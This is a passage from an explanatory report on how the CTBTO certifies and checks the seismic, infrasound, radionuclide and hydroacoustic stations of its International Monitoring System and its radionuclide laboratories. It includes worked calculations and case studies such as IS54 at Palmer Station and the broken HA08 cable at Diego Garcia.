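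| Samples per second | At least 40 (4 for long-period sensors) | At least 240 | At least 50 | At least 10 |
| Timing error | At most 10 ms, and 1 ms between sensors in an array | At most 10 ms | At most 10 ms | At most 1 ms |
| Calibration | Within 5% in amplitude and 5° in phase | Within 1 dB | Within 5% in amplitude and 5° in phase | Within 5% in amplitude |

When a sensor's own noise is 10 decibels (dB) below the ground noise, it has a tenth of the ground noise's power. At 18 dB below, it has about a sixtieth. Timing matters especially in an array because analysts work out a signal's direction from tiny differences in when it reaches each sensor.

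Some of these figures are less demanding than they look. The experts set the infrasound noise limit in the 1990s, using the best information they had about how quiet the air can be. Marty reports that the quietest air the network has since recorded is about 16 decibels below their reference level. The noise of a sensor that only just meets the requirement would therefore be only 2 decibels below the real minimum, when engineers generally want at least 10.

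Infrasound data must also reach Vienna within five minutes. Over a year, each station must deliver at least 98 per cent of the data due from it. It can therefore be off for a total of 7.3 days, or 29 minutes a day, and still pass. A broken part on a remote island could easily use up the year's allowance before a replacement arrives.

The Secretariat's way of counting makes this a bit easier. A station must be able to store at least seven days of data, at the site or at the National Data Centre, and send them later. It may therefore lose nothing if only the link to Vienna fails, but data missed during a power failure are never recorded. The Secretariat does not count strings of zeros or constant values as data.

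For infrasound stations, the Secretariat also counts only the minimum number of sensors that a station needs to do its job. For a station with four sensors, that minimum is three, so it can score 100 per cent with one sensor not working, even though it may detect less. IS46 in Russia, which has four sensors, lost one between 2012 and 2014, and its ability to detect signals fell sharply.

The 98 per cent rule will apply strictly only once the treaty is in force. Until then the Commission sets interim targets, such as 90 per cent for 2014 to 2017.

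### Testing the instruments

CTBTO's 2017 presentation describes how the Secretariat checks infrasound equipment. In a process called type approval, an expert laboratory tests several units of a manufacturer's new model, and the Secretariat approves or rejects the model based on the laboratory's report. The manufacturer then tests every device before delivery. After installation, engineers measure the complete system's response, and this initial calibration becomes the baseline for a check at least once a year.

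Seismic equipment had no such written scheme in 2017, except for the yearly calibration, in which the operator sends an electrical signal through a coil in the seismometer and measures the response. Laboratories did test the equipment, however. Sandia tested digitizers for the network in three main ways:

- Engineers apply a precisely known voltage, to find out how many digital counts the device gives per volt.
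- They close off the input with a resistor, so that whatever the device still records is its own noise.
- They feed in a signal synchronized with GPS, to check the time stamps.

*Technical Requirements to Signal Detection at Seismic Stations*, by Szekely, Starovoit and colleagues, reports one timing test in which the error was 46 microseconds, more than 200 times smaller than the 10-millisecond limit.

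It is harder to measure a seismometer's own noise, because the ground is never completely still. Engineers get round this by placing two seismometers on the same pillar. Both record the same ground motion, but each adds its own independent noise. Let *X* be the power of the ground motion at some frequency, *N*₁ and *N*₂ the noise of the two instruments, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ their known responses, which describe how they turn motion into output. The power spectra of the two outputs are then

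*P*₁₁ = |*H*₁|²(*X* + *N*₁)  and  *P*₂₂ = |*H*₂|²(*X* + *N*₂).

The cross-spectrum, which measures what the two outputs have in common, contains only the ground motion:

*P*₁₂ = *H*₁*H*₂\**X*,

where the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. Eliminating *X* gives the noise of the first instrument in terms of things the engineers can measure:

*N*₁ = *P*₁₁/|*H*₁|² − *P*₁₂/(*H*₁*H*₂\*).

If the two instruments are equally noisy, this simplifies to *N* = *X*(1/γ − 1), where γ² is the coherence, a measure, from 0 to 1, of how closely the two recordings agree. For the noise to be 10 decibels below the ground motion, *N* must be a tenth of *X*. So γ must be 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the coherence about 0.83.

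Szekely and colleagues applied the method to a seismometer and preamplifier for PS22 at Matsushiro in Japan. Together they met the noise requirement only below 6 hertz, but a seismic station must cover frequencies up to 16 hertz. Results like this help the Secretariat choose better equipment for a site.

The Chaparral 5 infrasound sensor passed its laboratory tests and went into the network, but it proved so sensitive to its surroundings that its response could drift well outside the limits, even in an insulated vault. Operators began replacing it in 2013. The Secretariat now wants any new model of infrasound sensor to run beside an existing station for at least three months before approving it.

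The infrasound network avoids relying on a single model of digitizer. In 2016 a software fault in GPS receivers caused the clocks in two types of digitizer to drift. The network used five types, so only some of its stations had the problem.

### Documents, a trial and a rehearsal at Mina

The station operator is responsible for preparing a station for certification. At US stations, Sandia helped with this and served as the Secretariat's point of contact. Sandia's engineers turned the Secretariat's manuals into checklists and sent them to the operator, during installation if possible, so that the operator could collect the documents along the way.

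The Secretariat asks for a great deal of paper. The operator has to document:

- who owns or leases the land, and who owns the equipment;
- the site survey, maps, and the coordinates of each sensor;
- the power supply and physical security;
- the specifications of the sensors and digitizers, with plots of their noise;
- the software, data formats and communications equipment, with any licences it needs;
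- every item in the inventory, including spare sensors;
- the staff and their experience, repair procedures, maintenance schedules and past breakdowns.

The last item may matter as much as the instruments. Marty considers the operator's skill and speed of response "by far the main drivers" of high data availability, and a certification team can't test those in a few days on site.

The Secretariat also wanted a long trial run before certification, "at least three months for some stations", according to Herrington and colleagues. During this trial Sandia looked for outages, gaps and spikes in the data, with help from the US National Data Centre and the prototype of the IDC. For PS47, the National Data Centre forwarded the data to Sandia, where software stored every packet in a readable form. An unusually short packet, for example, could mean that data had dropped out. If the operator changed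 the station's configuration during the trial, the evaluation might take longer. For infrasound stations, Marty gives a usual period of six months to a year.

Sandia then rehearsed the Secretariat's visit. Its engineers compared the wiring with the diagrams and the equipment with the inventory. They also ran a set of tests that the Secretariat had specified, many of which involved deliberately causing a fault. They checked whether the station recovered from a power failure and a reboot, how well it worked without GPS, and whether it stored data while communications were down and sent them afterwards. They also tested its security system and digital signatures.

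Provoking failures is useful because a station might run perfectly for three months and never lose its GPS signal, so the trial alone would not show what happens when it does. Staged failures usually test one fault at a time, but Marty notes that real data losses sometimes come from a combination of problems that is hard to predict or simulate.

### The Secretariat's visit and decision

After the operator corrected the faults from the rehearsal, the US Department of Defense sent the Secretariat a certification manual for the station and arranged a visit. The Secretariat forms a certification team for each station. The team discussed its questions with the operator and Sandia, then chose the tests, which the two sides carried out together.

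Some time after the visit, the team sent the United States a formal list of issues. These could fall into four classes:

- actions required before certification;
- strong recommendations;
- requests for additional information;
- corrections to the documents.

Only the first class, judging by its name, makes certification conditional on a change to the station. In practice, the discussion could continue until the team felt all its concerns had been resolved.

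The team then sent its recommendation to the Certification Group, another body within the Secretariat, which made the decision and notified everyone involved. The signatories do not vote on individual stations. The Group has some room for judgement because, as Herrington and colleagues write, a station need only "substantially meet the minimum technical requirements". PS47 passed, and Sandia expected to use the same techniques at all the remaining US stations.

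Certification is fairly cooperative. The operator knows most of the tests in advance and can practise them, and the Secretariat often helps to design or pay for the station that it later judges. This works well for getting a station running. It would be a weaker safeguard against a host that sought certification for a station it had deliberately made less sensitive, though the noise measurements and months of data would make some tricks difficult.

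### IS54 at Palmer Station

In 2017, the infrasound station IS54 in Antarctica was one of five planned infrasound stations for which negotiations were on hold because of unresolved problems with land, security or politics. The Wilson Alaska Technical Center, which runs the station, later spent several years designing and preparing it.

Power was the main difficulty at Palmer. Marty found that power problems accounted for half of all downtime in the infrasound network, and Palmer cannot easily get more fuel. The engineers chose solar panels and batteries, so the station had to run on half the power that other stations in the network use, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks. They shipped about 7,000 pounds (3.2 tonnes) of batteries.

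The installation team arrived on a 24-metre sailing boat and lived on board for the 20 days of work. According to CTBTO, they carried the equipment by hand to four sites, levelled the rock, and installed a vault and a wind-noise filter at each. The team included a Secretariat engineer, so the organization that would certify the station also helped to install it.

The filters are hoses spread over the ground. Each lets in air at a different point, and the sensor measures the average pressure. Gusts differ from point to point and partly cancel out, whereas infrasound has much longer waves and reaches all the points at almost the same time. Each site at Palmer has four hubs with 24 hoses each, or 96 hoses. If each hose acts as one inlet, the square-root rule for seismic arrays also applies, and wind noise could fall by a factor of almost ten.

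The trial lasted six or seven months, from the first data in March 2026 to the certificate on 5 October. That is at the short end of the usual range, but it included the Antarctic winter, when solar panels produce least, so it tested the power supply better than the same number of summer months would have. It was too short to show how the batteries will perform after several winters.

IS54 has four sensors, the minimum. In 2003 a group of experts recommended eight, because a station with four loses much of its ability to detect signals when one fails. The Secretariat has followed this advice at most new stations, except where land or cost made it impossible. During the installation, the Secretariat's engineer visited planned sites for further sensors on nearby Amsler Island, so the station may eventually have more.

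A station can wait years for certification after it is built. Installation of IS16 in China was complete in January 2017, and the Secretariat expected to certify the station within about two years, but did not do so until 2025.

### Revalidation

When an operator replaces worn-out equipment, the station may end up rather different from the one the Secretariat certified. The Secretariat therefore reviews the certificate after any change that significantly affects the station's response, detection capability, data availability or data quality. The procedure for this review, which it calls revalidation, is much like the original certification.

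In 2025, for example, the Commission and the operator completed a major renovation of PS17, a primary seismic station at Lahti in Finland, and the Secretariat revalidated it. The Secretariat also revalidated IS35 at Tsumeb in Namibia and IS5 at Hobart in Australia, CTBTO reports. The Commission worked on 62 such projects at certified facilities that year and completed 13. All 62 require revalidation, including the upgrade at Norilsk, which was still in progress.

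Rebuilding a station can be harder than building it, because the operator is supposed to keep sending data during the work. The station is allowed only 7.3 days of downtime a year, so the operator can't switch everything off for a month. It may replace the sensors one by one, run a temporary station, or build a new station next to the old one and switch over once the new one has passed its tests.

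Revalidation can also uncover old problems. At some stations, including IS55 in Antarctica, the wind filters had hoses with drilled holes about a millimetre wide. Marty explains that even small differences between the holes change what the sensor records, and revalidation visits found such differences.

Revalidation normally follows a change to a station, so a station that slowly deteriorates is not automatically revalidated. Operators also sometimes make small changes without repeating all the tests. The yearly calibration and the IDC's routine monitoring should catch some of the problems that revalidation misses. CTBTO (2024) lists poor data availability, noisy data and failure to meet the minimum technical requirements among the reasons for renovating infrasound stations.

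### What a certificate shows

A certificate is good evidence that a station worked when it was certified, because the Secretariat had received months of its data, examined the equipment and checked that the station could recover from common failures. A certificate is weaker evidence about things that nobody could measure properly. Until 2012 the Secretariat could not calibrate a complete infrasound station on site to its own standard, so its staff checked only that the sensor and digitizer basically worked. By then it had certified more than 40 of the 60 infrasound stations.

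The solution was to install a reference sensor beside the station's own and compare their recordings of natural infrasound on calm days. At IS16 the result was within 0.8 per cent of the expected value, and the limit is 5 per cent. The Secretariat installed the first permanent equipment of this kind in 2015, at IS26 in Germany. By 2017 two stations had it and both met the requirements, but most others still had no such check. In 2025 specialists were still discussing significant gaps in on-site calibration.

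A certificate also does not oblige the host to keep transmitting, because it is only a finding by the Secretariat about the station. A host shows its willingness by letting the Secretariat's team in and sending data for months before certification, but governments and their interests change, and officials can halt transmission from a station in perfect condition within minutes.

CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified* announced the certification of PS21, near Tehran, and explained that a station is certified when it meets all the specifications "and is sending reliable data". Iran later stopped sending data from the station, and data from certified stations in China were also interrupted for a time. Only a separate commitment, such as a facility agreement, can bind the host to keep sending data, though the Commission can also give the operator a reason to continue by paying it to run the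 station.

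## Radionuclide stations and the 16 laboratories

Seismic and infrasound stations produce only data, but a radionuclide station also keeps a physical sample, either a used filter or a small quantity of xenon. The station's operator can send the sample abroad for one of the 16 laboratories to measure.

### Why radioactivity is the proof

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium nuclei into radioactive fragments, and its neutrons make other radioactive isotopes in the surrounding material. A chemical explosion of any size produces neither, because it rearranges atoms without changing their nuclei. CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* therefore calls these radioactive products the "smoking gun".

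The remains also have to be recent. Barium-140 has a half-life of just under 13 days, so none is left from the atmospheric tests of the last century. Reactors also make fission products, but over months, whereas an explosion makes them all at once. Because the isotopes decay at different rates, their proportions can indicate when an explosion happened, and possibly whether it was underground, underwater or in the air.

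Radionuclide stations cannot detect an underground test that traps all its gases, because no radioactive material reaches them, even if the seismic network records the explosion clearly.

### One day's air at a particulate station

A blower draws air through a filter for about a day to collect radioactive particles. The filter then rests for about a day before a detector counts its gamma rays for most of a third day. *New filter material for particulate stations* (Hermanspahn, Nadalut and colleagues) gives the required air flow, and *Performance characterization of the Radionuclide Aerosol Sampler/Analyzer air sampler* (Burnett and Miley, 2021) gives the minimum counting time. In *A Gamma-Gamma Coincidence Detection System for Radionuclide Aerosol Monitoring*, Couture, Carmen and colleagues write that counting must last as long as collection. They put the whole cycle at 72 hours but are unsure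 whether that is a formal requirement.

The table compares these figures with a real sample from Kaitaia, New Zealand, whose collection began on the evening of 30 December 2000. *The radionuclide monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation* includes the sample's measurement report.

| Step | Rule | Kaitaia sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air flow | More than 500 m³ an hour | 825 m³ an hour |
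| Collection | Same length as counting | 23.9 hours |
| Decay | No separate figure | 24.6 hours |
| Counting | More than 20 hours | 23.3 hours |
| Whole cycle | 72 hours | 71.8 hours |

The filter had 19,720 cubic metres of air pass through it. It must catch at least 80 per cent of particles 0.2 micrometres across, and the filter and air intake together must catch at least 60 per cent of particles 10 micrometres across.

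Engineers measure a filter's efficiency by stacking two of the same kind, because they don't know exactly how much dust was in the air. If each catches a fraction *r* of the particles that reach it, the first collects *r* of the total and the second collects *r*(1 − *r*). The ratio of the second to the first is 1 − *r*, which doesn't depend on the total. Hermanspahn and colleagues did this with beryllium-7, an isotope that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. The filters now in use caught 93 per cent. One possible replacement caught only 60 per cent. Another caught 96 per cent but formed too thick a disc when pressed, which reduced the detector's efficiency by 15 per cent. Few companies make filters this good, so the network depends on a small number of suppliers.

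At a manual station, the operator removes the filter and presses it into a disc. At other stations, an automatic system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States seals the filter in plastic and moves it to the detector.

The day of waiting reduces interference from radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Its decay products stick to dust and emit gamma rays that hide weaker signals. The most persistent, lead-212, falls to about a fifth of its activity in 24 hours, while barium-140 loses only 5 per cent. Couture and colleagues note that a longer wait improves sensitivity at stations with a lot of radon but worsens it at stations with little.

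The filter then goes in front of a high-purity germanium detector. Each isotope emits gamma rays of known energies, so the peaks in the spectrum, a plot of counts against energy, show which isotopes are present and how much of each. A peak at 1,332 kiloelectronvolts must be no more than 2.5 kiloelectronvolts wide, or peaks from different isotopes would overlap. A very large release nearby could make the filter too radioactive to count properly. Burnett and Miley suggest adding a small second detector that would reduce the air flow before this happened.

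The station sends one full spectrum a day to Vienna. Ansaranta, Ala-Heikkilä and Aarnio found in *Comparison of radionuclide data analysis results* (2001) that 94 per cent of the IDC's automatic results reached Finland within ten minutes of the end of counting. Transmission is thus a tiny part of the delay for a particle caught in the first hour of collection, since counting ends almost three days later.

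IDC analysts review the automatic result and place the sample in one of five levels. Samples at levels 1 and 2 contain only natural isotopes. Level 3 samples contain man-made isotopes that are usual at that station, such as traces from the Chornobyl accident at some European stations. Samples at levels 4 and 5 contain isotopes relevant to the treaty. A level 5 sample may contain several of them and needs immediate attention.

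### The smallest amount a station can detect

The minimum detectable concentration is the smallest concentration that a station would reliably notice. A common formula for it is

MDC = (2.71 + 4.65√*B*) / (*ε* × *I* × *V* × *t* × *k*).

*B* is the number of background counts under the peak, and the top line is the number of extra counts needed to detect a real signal, with the risks of a false alarm and of a missed signal each set at 5 per cent. On the bottom line, *ε* is the share of gamma rays the detector registers, *I* is the number of gamma rays of the chosen energy per decay, *V* is the volume of air, *t* is the counting time in seconds, and *k* corrects for decay since the particles were in the air.

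A station at the minimum air flow collects 12,000 cubic metres of air in a day and counts the sample for 86,400 seconds. For the main peak of barium-140, *I* is about 0.24 and *k* about 0.9. If *ε* is 0.07 and *B* is 2,500, both illustrative values, the numerator is 235 counts. The result is about 15 microbecquerels per cubic metre, within the required range of 10 to 30. This equals 15 decays a second in a million cubic metres of air. At that concentration, the air drawn through the filter would contain fewer than 300,000 atoms of barium-140.

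Raising the air flow to Kaitaia's 825 cubic metres an hour would bring the figure down to about 9 if the background stayed the same. The background would rise slightly, because more air brings more radon products. If they caused all of it, the figure would be between 11 and 12. Halving both collection and counting to 12 hours would make the figure two to three times worse. But shorter samples would show more precisely when the particles arrived, helping analysts trace the wind back to the source, so designers look for better detectors and stronger air flow to make up the loss.

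When the Secretariat certifies a station, it checks much of this independently. According to *Verifying the Operational Set-Up*, the Secretariat tests the air flow and the detector, and certified laboratories measure samples that a second sampler collected alongside the station's own.

### How a noble gas system works

Particles from an underground explosion mostly stay in the rock, but xenon can seep out through cracks, sometimes long afterward, because it is a gas that hardly reacts with anything.

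A system has to process a lot of air to collect xenon, because ten cubic metres contain less than a millilitre of it. The system dries the air, removes the carbon dioxide and passes the rest over activated charcoal, which holds xenon more strongly than it holds nitrogen or oxygen. Heating the charcoal releases the xenon, and further steps remove other gases, especially radon. The system also measures the total xenon it has extracted, nearly all of it stable, to determine how much air the sample represents.

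Some systems then record a gamma spectrum, as a particulate station does. Others surround the gas with two detectors, one for electrons and one for gamma rays, and count only when both respond at the same time. This removes most of the false counts, because radioactive xenon often emits both together, while background radiation usually sets off only one detector.

The systems detect four radioactive xenon isotopes: xenon-131m, xenon-133, xenon-133m and xenon-135. Their half-lives range from 9.1 hours to 11.9 days. The ratios between the isotopes help analysts distinguish between possible sources, and they do not change if some of the gas leaks out.

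Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon. *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020) notes that the factories' releases can have isotope ratios indistinguishable from those of a nuclear explosion. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time resolution requirements for civilian radioxenon emission data* that this background weakens the noble gas network as a means of verification. One remedy they discuss is modelling how each day's civilian releases travel to predict what a station should measure, but this requires detailed knowledge of the releases.

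The Secretariat is also measuring the background directly. In 2025 it had three transportable systems in Japan, at Horonobe, Mutsu and Fukuoka, CTBTO reports. The Horonobe and Mutsu systems have been helping to trace the source of frequent xenon detections at the Takasaki station. Another option is to look for argon-37 as well, because pressurised water reactors seem to release very little of it. At moderate distances, only an accidental restart without the degassing system would stand out from the natural level. But argon-37 is hard to measure, and for now its use is planned only for on-site inspections.

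The term "smoking gun" fits a filter full of fresh fission products better than it fits xenon. Xenon alone may show only that a nuclear process took place somewhere upwind. It becomes much stronger evidence if seismic stations have located an explosion and the wind could have carried the gas from there at the right time.

### Why 40 of the 80 stations

The treaty contains no technical reason for starting noble gas monitoring at 40 stations. The number came out of the bargaining with China, and half the network is an obvious compromise. Under paragraph 10 of Part I of the Protocol, the 40 stations are a starting point. At its initial session, the Conference is to approve the Commission's recommendation of which 40 come first. At its first regular annual session, it must decide on a plan to extend noble gas monitoring to the whole network.

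### What the laboratories do

A laboratory can measure a sample for longer, with better equipment and less background radiation, than a remote station can. It may confirm a station's result or give a more precise one, and it can temporarily take over the analysis if a station's detector fails. The laboratories analysed 4,587 particulate samples between January 2006 and July 2025, according to *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network* by Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues.

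Most of these were routine checks on the stations. Each certified station typically sends one sample a quarter to one laboratory. Nizamska, Rozmaric and colleagues write in *Radionuclide IMS Network QA/QC programme* that the Secretariat picks the sample at random from the last 20 whose spectra the IDC has released, giving priority to those containing man-made isotopes.

The station operator cuts a level 5 sample in half and sends one half to the nearest laboratory and the other to a laboratory chosen at random. The analysis can take seven days, not counting transport. The host state may exclude up to a quarter of the certified laboratories, currently three of the 14, so it can keep a sample from a particular rival but cannot choose which laboratories analyse it.

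The second laboratory matters because the nearest one may belong to the host. Russia's laboratory is part of its Ministry of Defence, and Britain's belongs to the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes the country's nuclear warheads. Each of the 16 laboratories is in a different state, so at least one of any two is outside the host's control. If one laboratory made a mistake or falsified its result, the other's result would probably differ.

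Each sample has a reference number that includes its date, which lets the Secretariat match a laboratory's report to the station's spectrum. The number cannot prove that the filter in the parcel is the original. However, the station sends its spectrum to Vienna before the operator learns that the sample will be sent to a laboratory, so anyone who swapped the filter afterwards would need one that gave a similar result.

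A second laboratory does not help if officials replaced the filter before the first count or fed clean air into the station, because both laboratories would correctly measure a misleading sample. The best protection against this is a downwind station in another country, which the host does not control. A host can also stop sending data altogether, as happened at some Russian stations in August 2019.

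Ordinary problems are common enough to make tampering hard to recognize. In 2023 and 2024, 46 analyses were cancelled because of lost parcels, customs problems, a lack of postal services, wrong samples and other difficulties. For the samples that arrived, the Secretariat compared the station's measurement of beryllium-7 with the laboratory's. The measurements agreed for 86.6 per cent of 483 routine samples. Of the 15 high-priority samples, which included routine samples sent as exercises, the measurements agreed for only eight and disagreed for five, and agreement was questionable for two.

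Nizamska and colleagues explain that radioactivity may not be spread evenly through a filter, so its halves can differ. This is plausible, but it makes a mismatch in a split sample weak evidence of tampering. The routine checks have helped find more mundane problems. One mismatch coincided with seasonal sandstorms, which may have made the samples uneven, and another led to the discovery that a detector's resolution had deteriorated.

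### Certifying a laboratory

The Secretariat bases its certification of laboratories on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and adds requirements from the draft manual for radionuclide monitoring. The ISO/IEC standard requires a quality system with documented methods, trained staff, calibrated equipment and a procedure for correcting mistakes.

After a laboratory is certified, Secretariat staff return every three years by default for a surveillance assessment. They have made about 70 such visits in 20 years. Rozmaric and colleagues report that assessors usually find between 10 and 20 things to correct, and that the laboratory typically takes two to six months to correct them. In 2025 the Secretariat completed assessments of the French, South African and British laboratories. A laboratory that falls short of the criteria may have to be revalidated.

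Laboratories must also take a proficiency test every year, in which they analyse a sample whose contents the organizers know. A laboratory that fails may stop receiving samples from stations. The Secretariat has run particulate tests since 2000, except in 2020, and 95 per cent of the results over the last decade were passes.

Organizers of proficiency tests can't easily send fresh bomb debris to laboratories around the world. *Proficiency test for gamma spectroscopic analysis* (Karhu, De Geer and colleagues, 2006) describes a test that used a spectrum simulated by software from an old measurement of weapons debris. Such a test checks how well a laboratory interprets a spectrum, but not how well it handles and measures a real filter.

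### Four xenon tests in 2017 and 2018

Xenon tests began later because laboratories had no agreed reference gas. Gohla reports in *Xenon Laboratory Intercomparison Exercises Performed in 2012* that two groups of laboratories differed by around 30 per cent that year, although the results within each group agreed very well. Without a reference value, the comparison could not show which group was right. For a comparison in 2014, Idaho National Laboratory in the United States and Seibersdorf Laboratories in Austria independently produced samples of known xenon-133 concentration. *Radioxenon standards used in laboratory inter-comparisons* reports that the two standards agreed well.

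Gohla, Inoue and colleagues, in *Status and results of Xenon Proficiency Test Exercises*, describe four trial tests that followed in 2017 and 2018. Six laboratories from the monitoring system and four from outside it took part. To pass, a laboratory had to identify the right isotopes without missing any or reporting any that were absent. Its measured values also had to be less than 20 per cent from the reference and pass a "zeta test", which divides the difference between the two values by their combined uncertainty:

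ζ = (*x* − *x*ref) / √(*u*² + *u*ref²).

The size of ζ had to be less than 3. If the reference value is 100 with an uncertainty of 3, and a laboratory reports 110 with an uncertainty of 4, then ζ is 10/5 = 2 and the laboratory passes. With a stated uncertainty of only 1, ζ would be about 3.2 and the laboratory would fail for understating its uncertainty. A laboratory could make ζ small by stating a huge uncertainty, but the 20 per cent limit would still apply, and the organizers also looked at the stated uncertainties.

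The monitoring system's laboratories met the 20 per cent limit in 94 per cent of cases and passed the zeta test in 98 per cent. They missed no isotopes and reported no false ones. Because some entered more than one set of results, they received 30 grades, of which 23 were A, six were A− and one was B. The outside laboratories received 18 grades, including five Fs that all went to two laboratories, so the test could distinguish good work from bad.

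These results are good, with some reservations. Most of the evidence concerns xenon-133, and only one sample tested xenon-133m. Xenon-135 was difficult to include because samples could take up to eight days to arrive, when less than a millionth of it would remain. Seibersdorf supplied reference gas and also ran one of the participating laboratories. Earlier work on the standards reported that they were traceable to international references, but Gohla and colleagues wrote that the available standards were not.

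### Why noble gas monitoring lags

By the end of 2025 the Secretariat had certified only 26 of the 40 required noble gas systems, and only five laboratories for noble gas analysis, compared with 14 for particulates. One reason is that noble gas technology was less developed when the treaty opened for signature. Nobody sold an automatic xenon system suitable for the network, so France, Russia, Sweden and the United States each developed one, and an international experiment tested them. The laboratories then needed reference gases and a way to grade their work. Formal xenon proficiency tests began only in 2021, two decades after those for particulates.

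Noble gas systems are also harder to keep running. CTBTO reports that their data availability was 87.3 per cent in 2024, compared with 95.5 per cent for particulate stations. The minimum for the radionuclide network is 95 per cent. Some of the work on noble gas therefore goes into replacing existing equipment. In 2025 the Commission had replacement projects under way at 12 certified noble gas systems and completed two more.

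CTBTO says the next generation of systems is more sensitive and reliable. One type is already certified and operating at stations in Brazil, Japan, Norway and Sweden, and three others are being introduced into the network. The Secretariat installed five next-generation systems in 2025. Better reliability would directly address the data shortfall. More sensitive systems can detect fainter traces of a test, but they will also pick up more xenon from reactors and medical isotope factories.

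## Diego Garcia and the undersea stations

Unlike the noble gas systems, the hydroacoustic stations have all been certified since 2017. But half of one station, HA08 at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, sent no data from 2014 until June 2026 because its cable had broken on the seabed. Repairs at sea are slow and expensive.

### Sound in the deep ocean

A hydrophone turns the pressure changes of a passing sound wave into an electrical signal. The negotiators needed only 11 hydroacoustic stations because low-frequency sound travels thousands of kilometres in a layer of the ocean called the SOFAR ("sound fixing and ranging") channel.

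Near the surface, water gets colder with depth, and sound travels more slowly in cold water. Further down, the temperature hardly changes, but the rising pressure speeds the sound up again. Sound is slowest in a channel between the two. According to Snell's law, sin *θ*/*c* stays constant along the path of the sound, where *c* is its speed and *θ* is the angle between the path and the vertical. Sound that leaves the channel enters faster water, so *θ* increases until the path is horizontal and bends back. Much of the sound therefore never reaches the surface or the seabed, where it would lose energy.

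Lawrence and colleagues note that the channel is deeper near the equator. The hydrophones are about 1,200 metres down at Diego Garcia, but only 550 metres down at the Crozet Islands, far to the south. Each floats at least 500 metres above the seabed on a vertical cable with a buoy at the top.

Engineers placed the three hydrophones on each cable about 2 kilometres apart in a horizontal triangle, or triplet. They chose this layout so that the two required backups also help to show where a sound comes from. According to CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic Supplier Event 2026* (2026), equipment at the triplet digitizes the signals and sends them to shore through an optical fibre. Equipment on shore adds GPS time and sends the data to Vienna by satellite.

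Five of the six hydrophone stations have two triplets, on opposite sides of an island, because land and shallow water block sound. The sixth, HA01 in Australia, has one. Haralabus, Stanley and colleagues (2017), in *Re-establishment of the IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04, Crozet Islands, France*, compared how that station's two triplets recorded an earthquake on the Southwest Indian Ridge. The waterborne signal was strong at the northern triplet, but the islands' underwater plateau partly blocked its path to the southern one.

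### Working out a bearing

Suppose hydrophone B is 2 kilometres due east of hydrophone A, and a distant sound reaches B 200 samples before it reaches A. At 250 samples a second, the delay Δ*t* is 0.8 seconds. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater. If the source is far enough away for the wavefront to be practically straight, then

cos *θ* = *c*Δ*t*/*d* = (1,500 × 0.8)/2,000 = 0.6,

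where *d* is the distance between the hydrophones and *θ* is now the angle between due east and the direction of the source. This makes *θ* about 53 degrees, but the source could be on either side of the line through A and B. Its compass bearing is either 37 degrees, roughly northeast, or 143 degrees, roughly southeast.

The third hydrophone, C, shows whether the sound came from the northeast or the southeast. If C lies to the north and completes an equilateral triangle, a sound from the northeast reaches C 331 samples before it reaches A, while a sound from the southeast reaches C 131 samples after A.

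A one-sample error in the first delay would change the bearing by about 0.2 degrees, or 7.5 kilometres at a distance of 2,000 kilometres. A 1 per cent error in the speed of sound would change the bearing about twice as much. But three hydrophones give two independent delays, which are enough to solve for both the speed and the bearing.

A computer measures the delay between two recordings by sliding one along the other until they match best, because recordings rarely start sharply enough for an analyst to time them to the nearest sample. Săceanu, Le Bras and colleagues used this method in *Observations of a coherent signal in the high-frequency range of IMS hydrophones* on a repetitive signal that both triplets at HA08 recorded on 1 January 2003. The delays suggested that the two triplets had picked up different sources.

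Analysts still need other stations to find the distance. If a triplet loses a hydrophone, the remaining two cannot show which of the two possible bearings is correct. Lawrence and colleagues report that one hydrophone failed in the southern triplet of HA10, at Ascension Island in the Atlantic.

### The break at Diego Garcia

HA08 was the first hydroacoustic station in the network, installed in March 2000 and certified that December. A 221-kilometre cable runs northwest from the island to one triplet, and a 70-kilometre cable runs southeast to the other (Turfitt 2017, *Naval Oceanography Assists International Monitoring System*). In March 2014 the northern triplet stopped sending data. Engineers located the fault by timing the reflection of a light pulse sent along the fibre. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass, so an echo from 189 kilometres away returns in just under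 2 milliseconds.

The southern triplet kept working. It was sensitive enough that analysts found a signal from North Korea's underground test of September 2017 in its data, although the automatic system had missed it. But the southern triplet could not fully replace the northern one, and Turfitt reports that coverage fell in the north central Indian Ocean. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes the affected area as the northern and western Indian Ocean.

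The gap was worse at first because the hydrophone station at the Crozet Islands did not start sending data until December 2016. The Indian Ocean has three of the six hydrophone stations, so for almost three years it had only two working triplets, one at Diego Garcia and one off Australia. Seismic stations would probably still have detected a large underwater explosion. The missing triplet mattered more for small explosions north or west of Diego Garcia, where the island and its shallows could block the sound from reaching the southern triplet.

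HA08 remained certified throughout. When the CTBTO celebrated the completion of the hydroacoustic network in June 2017, one of the network's 11 triplets had not worked for more than three years.

### Why it took 12 years

Planning took up some of the time. The US Navy did not finish surveying the seabed until February 2017, and the survey was meant to help the parties choose between repairing the cable and replacing it. *The sustainment of the IMS Hydrophone Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT*, by Haralabus, Stanley and Zampolli, reports that the Secretariat then studied the options with independent experts. The broken cable had also carried the triplet's power, so nobody on shore could test the hydrophones, and a ship might have crossed an ocean to reconnect a triplet that no longer worked.

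Even so, the planning hardly accounts for 12 years, and money probably explains much of the rest. Lawrence and colleagues write that hydrophone stations cost much more to install or repair than any other type. The Commission had just rebuilt one hydrophone station and was about to install another. HA08 still had a working triplet, so work there would have been easy to put off.

Under the treaty's funding rules, the Organization pays for the upkeep of hydroacoustic stations, but CTBTO credits the repair to the United States and Britain, with additional support from Denmark, Finland, Israel and Slovakia. In 2025 the Secretariat tested the shore end of the cable, ordered the replacement section and inspected a suitable ship.

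### Recovering and splicing the cable

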